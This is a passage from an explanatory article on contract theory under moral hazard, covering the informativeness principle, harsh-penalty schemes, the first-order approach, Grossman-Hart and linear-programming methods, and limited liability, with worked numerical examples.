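This comparison holds the weight fixed but not the repairman's utility, which is ¾ when his effort is hidden and 0 when it is visible. If the principal had to leave him with a utility of ¾ in both cases, she would ask for an effort of about 0.76 when she could see it.

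| | Effort | Average pay | Principal's profit | Repairman's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden effort | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Visible effort, same weight | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Visible effort, same utility | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

On the second comparison, the hidden action costs her 0.13 in profit, or about two fifths of what she could have had.

### Which information belongs in the contract

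If the principal can also learn which part of the machine failed, she should pay the repairman more for the same running time when that part was outside his control, because the breakdown is then no evidence against him.

Holmström turned this observation into a general result, now known as the *informativeness principle*. (Steven Shavell published a version in the same year.) Let *y* be a signal that both parties see in addition to the result *x*. A contract that uses *y* can make both of them strictly better off if and only if *y* tells something about the agent's effort that *x* does not already tell. In symbols, *y* is useless exactly when the joint density splits into two factors, only one of which involves effort:

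*f*(*x*, *y*|*a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*).

Even a very noisy signal passes this test. If the principal makes pay depend slightly on the signal, the gain in incentives is proportional to the size of the adjustment, while the cost of the extra risk is proportional to its square, so a small enough adjustment always makes the principal better off.

The proof assumes that the agent has a single best response to the original contract, and that it lies strictly between his lowest and highest possible effort. His utility must be the value of money to him minus his disutility of effort, and the two parties must agree on the probabilities. The signal must cost nothing, and the principal must be free to use any form of contract. If she has to use a straight-line schedule, for instance, an informative signal may not help her. The principle also doesn't measure how much a signal is worth, so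 if collecting it costs even a little, she may do better to ignore it.

Insurance deductibles are a direct application. Suppose a homeowner's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglars take. A break-in is then evidence about his precautions, but the amount stolen provides no further evidence. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge him a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss, however large. If his precautions also affect the size of the loss, as a sprinkler does in a fire, his share should generally depend on the damage as well.

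### Rare and very harsh penalties

Some results prove that the agent slacked. Suppose the result equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the principal wants an effort of 5, any result below 5 shows that the agent fell short. She can pay a flat wage for a result of 5 or more and threaten a severe penalty for anything less. An agent who works as intended never suffers the penalty and bears no risk, so the principal reaches the first best.

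When results are normally distributed, every result is possible at every level of effort, so no result proves how hard the agent worked. Mirrlees (1999), in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975, showed that the principal can still come as close to the first best as she likes. She pays a flat wage unless the result falls below a very low cutoff, and then she imposes a very harsh penalty.

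Let *D* be the utility the agent loses if he is penalized. When he works as intended, let *F* be the probability that the normally distributed result falls below the cutoff, and let *f* be the density at the cutoff. A little more effort reduces the chance of the penalty at the rate *f*, so he has the right incentive when *Df* = *c*′(*a*). The penalty lowers his expected utility by *DF*, which equals *c*′(*a*)*F*/*f*. As the cutoff moves down, *F* and *f* both shrink towards zero, but *F* shrinks faster, so the expected loss goes to zero.

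The following figures are for a case in which effort *a* costs *a*²/2, the principal wants an effort of 1, and the result has a standard deviation of 1.

| Cutoff, in standard deviations below the expected result | Chance of the penalty | Size of the penalty, in utility | Average loss to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4.1 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 18.5 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 226 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 673,000 | 0.19 |

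The hidden action costs the principal only the increase in the flat wage needed to make up for the average loss. She can always reduce this cost by choosing a lower cutoff and a harsher penalty, but she can never bring it to zero, because a flat wage without any penalty gives no incentive. For every contract there is a better one, so the problem as stated has no solution. The rule for pay also fails for very low results, because its right side becomes negative while its left side is always positive.

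The result requires an agent whose utility can fall without limit, and it depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, about which a real principal knows very little. If very bad luck is more common than under a normal distribution, a terrible outcome may be almost as likely after hard work as after slacking, and the threat becomes costly. Holmström calls the scheme extremely unrealistic, but the result was hard to dismiss because effort plus normally distributed noise is about the most natural example an economist could pick.

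An optimal contract exists again if pay cannot fall below some limit. Holmström assumed such a limit in his 1979 paper because the agent's wealth is finite. He and Paul Milgrom later avoided the problem by letting the agent adjust his effort over time, which leads to pay that is linear in results.

### When the first-order approach fails

Mirrlees's 1975 paper also showed that the first-order approach can give wrong answers. The first-order condition holds wherever a small change in effort makes no difference to the agent, but he may still gain from a large change.

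Suppose the result is effort plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and effort *a* again costs *a*²/2. The principal offers a bonus worth 7.52 units of utility for any result above 3. At an effort of 3, the first-order condition holds, and slightly more or less effort would make the agent worse off. He earns the bonus half the time, so his expected payoff is 3.76 − 4.5 = −0.74. With almost no effort, he would occasionally earn the bonus by luck, and his expected payoff would be about 0.01. He therefore chooses almost no effort. Adding a fixed payment to make the contract acceptable doesn't change this, because he receives it whatever his effort.

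A principal who relies on the first-order condition may thus expect an effort that the agent will not choose. Holmström knew of this problem in 1979 and wrote that "regrettably we have to leave the question about its validity open". In the repairman example he could check the answer directly, because the repairman's payoff has only one peak.

Some economists gave up the shortcut and, from 1983, computed the cheapest contract for each action separately. Others looked for conditions under which the shortcut is valid.

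Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, proved that two conditions are enough to justify this approach. The first is the monotone likelihood ratio property, which makes pay rise with the result. The second is a strong form of diminishing returns to effort, in which each extra unit of effort reduces the chance of falling short of any given result by less than the unit before. A pay schedule that rises with the result works like a series of small bonuses for passing successive levels. Under the second condition, the chance of earning each bonus grows with effort at a diminishing rate, so the agent's expected reward does too. His payoff then has a single peak, and the first-order condition identifies his best choice of effort.

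Mirrlees had stated the same conditions in 1976, but according to Stole his proof had a subtle gap. A common version of the argument is circular because it uses the pay rule to show that pay rises with the result, but the rule depends on the first-order approach being valid. Rogerson avoided this by starting from a weaker constraint, under which the agent may want to work harder than intended but not less hard. He then showed that the best contract leaves the agent content with the intended effort.

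The condition on returns to effort is very restrictive. If the result is effort plus noise, larger values of the noise must always be more likely than smaller ones, which rules out the bell curve. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, objected that very few textbook distributions satisfy the condition, and that Rogerson's conditions do not work when the principal sees more than one relevant signal.

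Jewitt replaced the condition with requirements on both the distribution and the agent's attitude to risk. Together they ensure that the best contract rewards each further improvement in results less than the last, so the agent again has a single best effort. They cover several common distributions, including the Poisson when the agent's aversion to a given gamble does not depend on his wealth.

Jewitt's conditions do not cover contracts with a floor on pay, in which pay stays flat up to some result and then rises. But Mirrlees had shown that without a floor there may be no best contract. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, point out that with normally distributed results and logarithmic utility, Jewitt's conditions hold but guarantee nothing, because the problem has no solution.

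Azevedo and Wolff keep the floor and prove that the first-order approach is valid if the agent's outside option is good enough, provided that likelihood ratios rise with the result and some technical conditions hold. When his outside option is poor, the principal can pay him nothing for mediocre results, which tempts him to give up, as in the bonus example. When it is good, she must offer him more to take the job, so he earns something even for mediocre results and has more to lose by giving up.

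In their main example, results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has $50,000 of his own and logarithmic utility. The approach fails if his outside option is equivalent to losing $1,000, but it works for every positive outside wage they show, up to $50,000. The best contract then pays nothing below some result and a constant share of anything above it, like a stock option. In another example, where extreme results are much more common, the approach fails at every outside wage that leaves the principal a profit.

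A principal can also check the answer after computing it. Azevedo and Wolff's procedure first solves the problem with the first-order condition alone, then searches for any effort the agent would prefer. If it finds one, it adds the corresponding incentive constraint and solves again. Each of their test cases took between 3 and 14 milliseconds.

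## Computing the cheapest contract for a chosen action, from 1983

The first-order approach optimizes the effort and the contract together, and it can produce an effort that the agent will not choose. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, split the problem into two steps. They first computed the minimum payment needed to induce each action, treating it as infinite if no contract induces the action. They then chose the action with the largest expected reward minus that payment.

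Once the principal fixes the action she wants, she can list the incentive constraints, one for each alternative. If the agent has ten possible actions, she imposes nine constraints. She no longer relies on a condition about small changes in effort, but she has to solve a separate problem for each action.

### Choosing utilities instead of wages

Suppose a risk-averse agent values a wage *w* at √*w*. Effort lowers his utility by 4 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. He can get a utility of 10 elsewhere. Since effort adds 0.4 to the chance of success, he will exert it only if the wage for success gives him at least 10 more units of utility than the wage for failure.

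This constraint is awkward when the unknowns are wages. Paying 100 for success and 0 for failure satisfies it, and so does paying 400 and 100. The schedule halfway between them, which pays 250 and 50, fails because its utilities differ by only 8.7. A computer that searches the wages that satisfy the constraint in small steps may therefore stop at a contract that is not the cheapest.

Grossman and Hart made the utilities the unknowns. Let *u*<sub>S</sub> be the utility of the wage for success and *u*<sub>F</sub> the utility of the wage for failure. A utility of *u* costs the principal *u*², so she minimizes

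0.8*u*<sub>S</sub>² + 0.2*u*<sub>F</sub>²

subject to two constraints:

- incentive: *u*<sub>S</sub> − *u*<sub>F</sub> ≥ 10;
- participation: 0.8*u*<sub>S</sub> + 0.2*u*<sub>F</sub> − 4 ≥ 10.

The constraints are now linear and the cost curves upwards in every direction, so the problem is a *convex program*. This means that a contract that no small change can improve is the cheapest overall. The method works for any risk-averse agent whose utility is the value of the money minus a cost of the action.

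At the cheapest contract both constraints hold with equality. If the agent expected more than 10, the principal could lower both utilities by the same amount, saving money without affecting his incentives. If the two utilities differed by more than 10, he would bear more risk than necessary. The solution is *u*<sub>S</sub> = 16 and *u*<sub>F</sub> = 6, so she pays 256 for success and 36 for failure. The expected wage is 0.8 × 256 + 0.2 × 36 = 212.

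If she could see his effort, she would pay him a flat wage of 196, which gives him a utility of 14. Because she can't, she pays 16 more on average to compensate him for risk. With square-root utility, this extra pay equals the variance of his utility, 0.8 × 0.2 × 10². It rises when results are weaker evidence of effort. For example, if an agent who slacked succeeded half the time, his utilities from success and failure would have to differ by 13.3 instead of 10, and the extra expected pay would be 28.

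In the second step, the principal compares effort with slacking. She can get slacking for a flat wage of 100, so effort costs her 112 more. Effort raises the chance of success by 0.4, so she wants it only if a success is worth at least 280 more to her than a failure. If she could see his effort, a difference of 240 would be enough. At a difference of 260, she chooses slacking because paying him to bear the risk makes effort too expensive.

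With more results and more actions, the cheapest contract satisfies an extended version of the earlier rule for pay. Let *f*<sub>*aj*</sub> be the probability of result *j* under the wanted action *a*, and *f*<sub>*kj*</sub> its probability under an alternative *k*. Then

1/*u*′(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>) = λ + Σ<sub>*k*</sub> μ<sub>*k*</sub>[1 − *f*<sub>*kj*</sub>/*f*<sub>*aj*</sub>],

where *s*<sub>*j*</sub> is the payment for result *j*. Each alternative action now has its own term. In the example, λ is 28 and μ is 8. These numbers are prices. A small rise in the agent's outside utility raises the minimum payment at a rate of 28 per unit, and a small rise in the utility of slacking raises it at a rate of 8 per unit.

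The participation constraint does not always hold with equality. Stole points out that if an agent's income affects how much he minds effort, leaving him extra money may make him cheaper to motivate. A wage floor can also prevent equality. If the agent in the example could get only 3 elsewhere, the calculation would give utilities of 9 and −1, but no wage gives him −1. The principal's best option is to pay 100 for success and nothing for failure, which gives the agent a utility of 4, one more than he needs to accept the job.

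### The linear program

Computer scientists usually assume a floor of zero and a risk-neutral agent. His utility from a payment is then the payment itself, so the principal's cost is also a straight-line function of the unknowns, and the convex program becomes a *linear program*. Let *t*<sub>*j*</sub> be the payment for result *j*, *q*<sub>*aj*</sub> the probability of result *j* under the wanted action *a*, and *c*<sub>*a*</sub> the cost of that action. The principal minimizes

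Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q*<sub>*aj*</sub>*t*<sub>*j*</sub>

subject to

- Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q*<sub>*aj*</sub>*t*<sub>*j*</sub> − *c*<sub>*a*</sub> ≥ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *q*<sub>*kj*</sub>*t*<sub>*j*</sub> − *c*<sub>*k*</sub> for every other action *k*;
- *t*<sub>*j*</sub> ≥ 0 for every result *j*.

In the three-action example of Dütting and colleagues, results are worth 0, 1 or 7. Action 1 costs nothing and always gives the result worth 0. Action 2 costs 1 and gives the results worth 1 and 7 equal chances. Action 3 costs 2 and gives them chances of 1/6 and 5/6. The payments for the three results are *t*₀, *t*₁ and *t*₇.

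The principal can induce action 1 by paying nothing. To induce action 2, she must pay at least 1 on average, or the agent would choose action 1. She can keep the average at exactly 1 by paying 2 only for the middle result. Paying 2 only for the top result also works, because action 3 would then bring the agent 1.67 on average and cost him 2.

Action 3 is harder to induce. Compared with action 2, it raises the chance of the top result by a third and lowers the chance of the middle result by a third, at an extra cost of 1. The constraint is therefore

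(*t*₇ − *t*₁)/3 ≥ 1,

so the top result must pay at least 3 more than the middle one. The cheapest way to do this is to pay 3 for the top result and nothing else, which costs 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 on average. The agent is then left with 0.5, so he also prefers action 3 to action 1.

| Action | Expected worth | Cost to the agent | Minimum payment | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
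| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The principal chooses action 3.

### Proving that nothing cheaper works

A short calculation shows that no contract induces action 3 for less than 2.5. Multiplying the constraint above by 2.5 gives

5/6 × (*t*₇ − *t*₁) ≥ 2.5.

The expected payment for action 3 is 1/6 × *t*₁ + 5/6 × *t*₇. Because *t*₁ cannot be negative, this payment is at least as large as the left side, which is at least 2.5.

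Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*, that finds the best proof of this kind. Here the dual assigns a weight λ<sub>*k*</sub> ≥ 0 to each alternative action, and the weighted incentive constraints add up to a lower bound on the expected payment. The dual maximizes that bound,

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> λ<sub>*k*</sub>(*c*<sub>*a*</sub> − *c*<sub>*k*</sub>),

subject to

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> λ<sub>*k*</sub>(*q*<sub>*aj*</sub> − *q*<sub>*kj*</sub>) ≤ *q*<sub>*aj*</sub> for every result *j*.

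The last condition ensures that the weighted sum never exceeds the expected payment. For action 3, the dual maximizes 2λ₁ + λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on actions 1 and 2. The middle result requires λ₁ − 2λ₂ ≤ 1, and the top result requires 5λ₁ + 2λ₂ ≤ 5. The solution is λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 2.5, which gives a bound of 2.5.

If some contract induces the action, the best lower bound equals the minimum payment. If none does, the dual value can grow without limit, which leads to a test for whether a principal can induce an action.

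The weights measure how much each alternative adds to the principal's costs. If action 2 cost the agent 0.9 instead of 1, the principal would have to pay 3.3 for the top result, or 2.75 on average. This would raise the minimum average payment by 0.25, which is 2.5 times the change in action 2's cost. The weight on action 1 is zero because the agent strictly prefers action 3 to it, so making action 1 slightly more attractive would not affect the contract.

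The weights are valid only for small changes. If the principal could rule out action 2 altogether, a payment of 2.4 for the top result would be enough, and the average payment would fall to 2, which equals the agent's cost. The agent therefore receives the extra 0.5 only because action 2 is available.

### How many results the principal pays for

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, note that a computer can solve these programs in time polynomial in the numbers of actions and results. They also show that with *n* actions, some optimal contract pays for at most *n* − 1 results.

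If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the set of allowed contracts, where at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are unknowns. With *m* results there are *m* unknown payments but only *n* − 1 incentive constraints, so at least *m* − *n* + 1 payments must be zero at that corner.

So a contract can be short even when the list of possible results is very long. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) considers results that are sets of items, such as the products a salesman sells. With 20 products there are more than a million possible results, and each extra product doubles the number. A short optimal contract still exists, but finding it is much harder.

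When the agent has two actions, the *n* − 1 rule leaves a single payment, which goes to the result with the highest likelihood ratio. The same holds in the three-action example, because action 1 never leads to a result the principal would pay for. The top result is 5/3 times as likely under action 3 as under action 2, while the middle result is a third as likely.

To see why the ratio is decisive, suppose the principal pays 1.5 for the middle result and 4.5 for the top one, which induces action 3 at an average cost of 4. She then drops the payment for the middle result and adds 0.3 to the top one. Under action 3, the agent's average loss of 0.25 from the first change is offset by an equal gain from the second. Under action 2, he loses 0.75 and gains 0.15. Action 2 is now less attractive, so the principal can cut the top payment from 4.8 to 3 and still induce action 3.

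Let ℓ be the highest likelihood ratio. For each unit of expected pay that the agent gets from this result under the wanted action, he would get 1/ℓ under the alternative, so only 1 − 1/ℓ of it motivates him. If the two actions differ in cost by Δ, the minimum payment is

Δ × ℓ/(ℓ − 1),

provided that this covers the cost of the wanted action. With Δ = 1 and ℓ = 5/3, the formula gives 2.5. If the best evidence were only 1.1 times as likely under the wanted action, the payment would be 11.

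A risk-averse agent would dislike such a contract because he would get nothing for most results. The pay rule therefore spreads his reward over many results.

### Limiting the largest payment

A principal with a fixed budget may care more about the largest payment she might have to make than about the average. *Delegated Classification* (2023) shows how to minimize the largest payment when there are two actions. The best contract pays the same sum for every result that is at least as likely under the wanted action as under the other.

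Suppose work costs the agent 1, slacking costs nothing, and the chances are as follows.

| Result | Chance if he works | Chance if he slacks | Payment with the lowest average | Payment with the lowest maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 |

The first contract costs 1.5 on average, and the second costs 2 on average but never pays more than 2.5. The second contract pays only if the agent reaches a pass mark. An agent who works misses it with probability 0.2, and one who slacks reaches it with probability 0.4. The required payment is the cost of effort divided by one minus the sum of these error rates, 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The test with the smallest total error therefore also requires the smallest budget. Dütting and colleagues report that Saig and co-authors proved a more general correspondence between optimal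 statistical tests and optimal contracts, but that the connection is looser with more actions.

### Why pay can fall as results improve

The optimal contract may pay less for a better result even when better results are always stronger evidence of costlier actions. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example with four actions and six results. The columns show what each result is worth to the principal.

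| | Cost | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Action 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Optimal payment | | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

The principal wants action 3, because action 4 would bring her only 0.1 more on average and cost the agent 0.2 more. Her payments must make him prefer action 3 to both the cheaper actions and action 4.

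A result of 5.2 occurs only under action 4, so the leader pays nothing for it. A result of 5.1 is good evidence against actions 1 and 2, but it is more likely under action 4 than under action 3, so she pays only a moderate amount. A result of 5 is equally likely under actions 3 and 4, so she can pay a lot for it. With these payments, she pays 2.04 on average and keeps 2.95.

The contract is hard to explain to an agent and easy to abuse. A salesman who brought in 5.1 would gain 1.89 by hiding a sale worth 0.1. If the principal requires that pay never fall as results improve, inducing action 3 costs her at least 2.56. She then does better to induce action 4 by paying 2.2 for any result of 5 or more, which leaves her 2.89. In this example, the simpler contract reduces her profit by only about 2 per cent.

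Stole notes that with more than two actions, the monotone likelihood ratio property no longer guarantees rising pay, and that in general one can prove only that pay does not fall everywhere. Grossman and Hart restored the guarantee by adding the same strong condition on diminishing returns that Rogerson later used to justify the first-order approach.

### Small errors in the inputs

The linear program treats the agent's costs and all the probabilities as known. In the three-action example, the optimal contract leaves the agent indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If action 3 costs him 2.01 instead of the assumed 2, he takes action 2. The principal still pays 3 whenever the top result occurs, which now happens half the time, and her profit falls from 3.5 to 2.5.

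To guard against an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two costs, the leader must raise the payment for the top result to 3.03. This adds 0.025 to the average payment, which is the error multiplied by 2.5, the dual weight on action 2.

The same weight applies in the other direction if the agent will accept an action slightly worse for him than his best one. Dütting and colleagues describe contracts for an agent who will follow a recommendation as long as doing so costs him no more than a small amount *ε*. With *ε* = 0.1, the principal can induce action 3 for 2.25.

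Errors about rare results can do more damage. In the example with low, middle and high results, suppose the principal believes an exceptional result has probability 0.01 if the agent works and 0.002 if he slacks. Its likelihood ratio of 5 is higher than that of high results in general, so the linear program puts all the pay on it. She offers 125 for an exceptional result and expects to pay 1.25 instead of 1.5. But if the true probability under slacking is 0.004, the agent expects 0.5 from slacking and 0.25 from working, so he slacks. She would need thousands of observations to tell 0.002 from 0.004 reliably, and the possible saving was only 0.25.

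### When a cheapest contract exists

The first step of Grossman and Hart's method assumes that a cheapest contract exists. They proved that one does when there are finitely many results and each has at least some fixed positive probability whatever the agent does. These conditions exclude Mirrlees's example, in which ever rarer and harsher penalties keep lowering the cost.

Rewards can cause the same problem. Suppose a risk-neutral agent with limited liability produces a normally distributed result with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 if he works, which costs him 1, and 0 if he slacks. A bonus of 2.93 for any result above 1 induces work at an average cost of 1.46. A bonus of 47 for any result above 3 also induces work and lowers the average cost to 1.06, and a bonus of about 32,000 for any result above 5 lowers it to 1.01. The likelihood ratio keeps rising with the result, so there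 is always a cheaper contract, though every contract that induces work costs more than 1 on average.

Economists at first avoided such cases by restricting the contracts. Kadan, Reny and Swinkels write in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems* (2009) that Holmström's 1979 proof needed limits both on pay and on how much pay could go up and down as results changed. They call the second limit ad hoc because a contract that breaks it might be better for the principal.

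Kadan and colleagues replaced these restrictions with two main economic conditions and some technical ones.

- The agent's utility and the principal's losses cannot fall without limit, which rules out Mirrlees's penalties.
- If the agent's utility can grow without limit, the cost of providing it must grow faster. This rules out the huge bonuses above, and it holds if an extra unit of money becomes almost worthless to a very rich agent.

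Their proof lets the principal pay with lotteries. Consider a contract that pays 1 if the *n*th decimal digit of the result is even and 0 if it is odd. As *n* grows, these contracts behave more and more like one that tosses a coin between 1 and 0 at every result, but they do not approach any fixed schedule of payments. Allowing lotteries gives the sequence a limit, and the principal can find a best contract among such limits.

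In many cases the principal doesn't need a lottery. A risk-averse agent who is paid in money would accept a certain payment smaller than the lottery's average payout, which saves her money. But a lottery can be strictly better when rewards come only in fixed sizes. If the only reward is a promotion, for example, a chance of promotion may be enough.

### Infinitely many actions

Grossman and Hart's list of constraints becomes infinite when the agent can choose any level of effort. A principal can approximate the problem with a fine grid of effort levels, but Grossman and Hart's method also needs a finite number of outcomes.

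Mirrlees had proposed another route in 1975. The principal keeps the first-order condition and adds *no-jump constraints*, each of which requires that the agent not prefer one particular alternative action. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, illustrate the idea with a simplified problem in the style of Mirrlees. The principal picks a number *z*, and the agent then picks an action *a* between −2 and 2. Their payoffs are

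- principal: *za* − 2*a*²;
- agent: −*za* − (*a*² − 1)².

The first-order approach gives *z* = 3/2 and *a* = 1/2, which would give the principal a payoff of 0.25. But when *z* = 3/2, the agent gets −1.31 from *a* = 1/2 and 1.62 from an action of about −1.15, so he would choose the second and the principal would get −4.38. Her best choice is *z* = 0, to which the agent responds with *a* = 1 or *a* = −1, and she gets −2.

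Adding two no-jump constraints, against the actions 1 and −1, is enough for the first-order approach to reach this answer. But the principal would have to know the answer to choose those two constraints. Ke and Ryan point out that no general method for finding the right constraints was known, and that trying every possibility is impractical.

Their own method looks for the single most troublesome alternative. It consists of three nested choices:

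1. The principal considers a target action.
2. For that target, she looks for the alternative action that would leave her with the lowest profit.
3. For each pair of target and alternative, she finds the best contract under which the agent does not prefer the alternative.

She then picks the target with the highest resulting profit. This order makes the problem manageable because the third step has only one incentive constraint. But it can overstate her profit, because the third step may use a different contract for each alternative, whereas a real contract must deter all of them at once. Ke and Ryan correct this by guaranteeing the agent a level of utility that may be higher than his outside option. They prove that with the right level, the method is exact if better results have higher likelihood ratios and some technical conditions hold.

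When the first-order approach is valid, both methods give the same contract. Ke and Ryan's method also covers cases where that approach fails, and it allows infinitely many possible results. However, it applies only when the result is a single number, and it assumes that an optimal contract exists.

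## Actions that cannot be induced and agents who must be overpaid, 1981 to 1991

Grossman and Hart's method assigns an infinite minimum payment to any action that no contract can induce. Such actions can exist even when the agent has only three to choose from.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.5 |
| High | 4 | 0.8 |

The principal sees only success or failure, so the agent's choice depends only on the bonus, the extra payment for success. The middle action raises the chance of success by 0.3 compared with the low one and costs the agent 3 more, so he prefers it only if the bonus is at least 10. The high action raises the chance by another 0.3 and costs only 1 more, so he prefers the middle action to the high one only if the bonus is at most 3.33. No bonus meets both conditions, so none can induce the middle action. As the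 bonus rises, the agent switches from the low action to the high one when it reaches 6.67.

An agent who tossed a coin to choose between the low and high actions would also succeed half the time, but at an average cost of 2 instead of 3.

### Cheaper imitations

Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, a paper mainly about renegotiation, gave the general condition. Let *q*<sub>*kj*</sub> again be the probability of result *j* under action *k*, and *c*<sub>*k*</sub> the cost of that action. No contract induces action *a* if and only if there are weights γ<sub>*k*</sub> ≥ 0 on the other actions, adding up to 1, such that

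- Σ<sub>*k*</sub> γ<sub>*k*</sub>*q*<sub>*kj*</sub> = *q*<sub>*aj*</sub> for every result *j*;
- Σ<sub>*k*</sub> γ<sub>*k*</sub>*c*<sub>*k*</sub> < *c*<sub>*a*</sub>.

In words, some mixture of other actions gives the same distribution of results at a lower average cost.

If such a mixture exists, no contract can induce action *a*. Under any contract, the mixture leads to each payment with the same probability as *a*, so it gives the agent the same expected pay at a lower expected cost. At least one action in the mixture is therefore better for him than *a*.

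The surprising part, as Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, points out, is that nothing else can stand in the way. The proof uses a 1956 theorem by the mathematician Ky Fan. If a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each by a non-negative weight and add them up to get an impossible statement, such as 0 ≥ 1. The inequalities here are the incentive constraints,

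Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*q*<sub>*aj*</sub> − *q*<sub>*kj*</sub>)*t*<sub>*j*</sub> ≥ *c*<sub>*a*</sub> − *c*<sub>*k*</sub>,

where *t*<sub>*j*</sub> is the payment for result *j*. If no payments satisfy them all, then for some weights that add up to 1, no payments satisfy

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*q*<sub>*aj*</sub> − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> γ<sub>*k*</sub>*q*<sub>*kj*</sub>)*t*<sub>*j*</sub> ≥ *c*<sub>*a*</sub> − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> γ<sub>*k*</sub>*c*<sub>*k*</sub>.

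If any bracket on the left differed from zero, a large enough reward or fine for that result would satisfy the inequality. Every bracket must therefore be zero and the right side must be positive, which are the two conditions above. In the example, the constraints are 0.3*b* ≥ 3 and −0.3*b* ≥ −1, where *b* is the bonus, and giving each a weight of one half yields 0 ≥ 1.

The same proof works for a risk-averse agent if *t*<sub>*j*</sub> stands for the utility of the payment and payments can give him any level of utility. Risk aversion then affects what an action costs the principal but not whether she can induce it.

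The middle action becomes inducible if its cost falls to 2 or less. At a cost of 1.5, for instance, any bonus between 5 and 8.33 works. The principal can also gain from observing more than success or failure, for example if she can tell modest successes from big ones and only the high action can lead to a big one.

| Action | Failure | Modest success | Big success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
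| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

She can now induce the middle action by paying 10 for a modest success and nothing otherwise. The agent gets 5 − 3 = 2 from the middle action, 2 from the low one and −2 from the high one. No mixture of the other two actions can reproduce the middle action's probabilities of each result, because neither makes a modest success as likely. Sekiguchi notes that an action is always inducible if it makes some result more likely, or less likely, than every other action. The highest level of effort meets this condition when better results are always stronger evidence of effort.

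### Does the principal want such an action?

If both parties are risk-neutral and the principal cares only about the results that payments can depend on, an action with a cheaper imitation is never the first best. The imitation brings her the same average income and costs the agent less, so at least one of the actions it mixes must create a larger total gain. In the first example, the middle action would be the best of the three only if a success were worth both at least 10 and at most 3.33, which is impossible.

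This reasoning fails for a risk-averse agent, because the wage that compensates him can rise faster than his disutility. Suppose the agent values a wage *w* at √*w*, the middle action lowers his utility by 2.2 instead of 3, and refusing gives him zero. If the principal could see his action, she would have to pay 4.84 for the middle action and 16 for the high one. With a success worth 30, she would keep 10.16 from the middle action, 8 from the high one and 6 from the low one, so the middle action is the first best. But she cannot induce it when she sees only success or failure, because a coin toss between the other two actions still gives the same chance of success at an average disutility of 2. Sekiguchi proved that the first-best action can be induced if it would also be the first best for a risk-neutral agent with the same costs.

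### The price of a floor on pay

Limited liability rules out fines, but a principal facing a risk-neutral agent can still induce every action that she could induce with fines. She can take a contract that includes fines and add the largest fine to every payment. No payment is then negative, and the agent's expected payoff from every action rises by the same amount, so the agent's choice does not change.

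Limited liability makes inducing an action more expensive for the principal. Without it, she could subtract a constant from every payment until the agent expected no more than his outside option. She could therefore get any inducible action at the first-best cost, as Xia (2026) notes in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*.

Even with two actions, the agent's expected pay can be much larger than his cost of working. Suppose working succeeds with probability 0.8 and slacking with probability 0.6, and working costs the agent 1. He works only if the bonus for success is at least 1/(0.8 − 0.6) = 5. The principal pays it with probability 0.8, so the minimum expected payment is 4 and the agent's rent is 4 − 1 = 3. He would also get 0.6 × 5 = 3 by slacking, because the bonus rewards success even when he makes no effort.

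In general, if the chances of success are *p*<sub>H</sub> with work and *p*<sub>L</sub> without it, and work costs *c*, then

- the bonus is *c*/(*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>);
- the minimum payment is *p*<sub>H</sub>*c*/(*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>);
- the rent is *p*<sub>L</sub>*c*/(*p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub>).

The rent makes the principal buy too little effort. If a success is worth *V* to her, effort is worth its cost of 1 once *V* reaches 5, because it raises the chance of success by 0.2. But she keeps 0.6*V* by paying nothing and 0.8*V* − 4 by paying for effort, so she pays for it only if *V* is at least 20. At *V* = 12, she lets the agent slack and keeps 7.2, although effort would create a total gain of 8.6.

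The problem worsens quickly as the two chances approach each other. In the table, the chance of success with work is fixed at 0.8 and the cost at 1.

| Chance of success if he slacks | Bonus | Minimum payment | Rent | Work is worth its cost from *V* = | Principal pays for it from *V* = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
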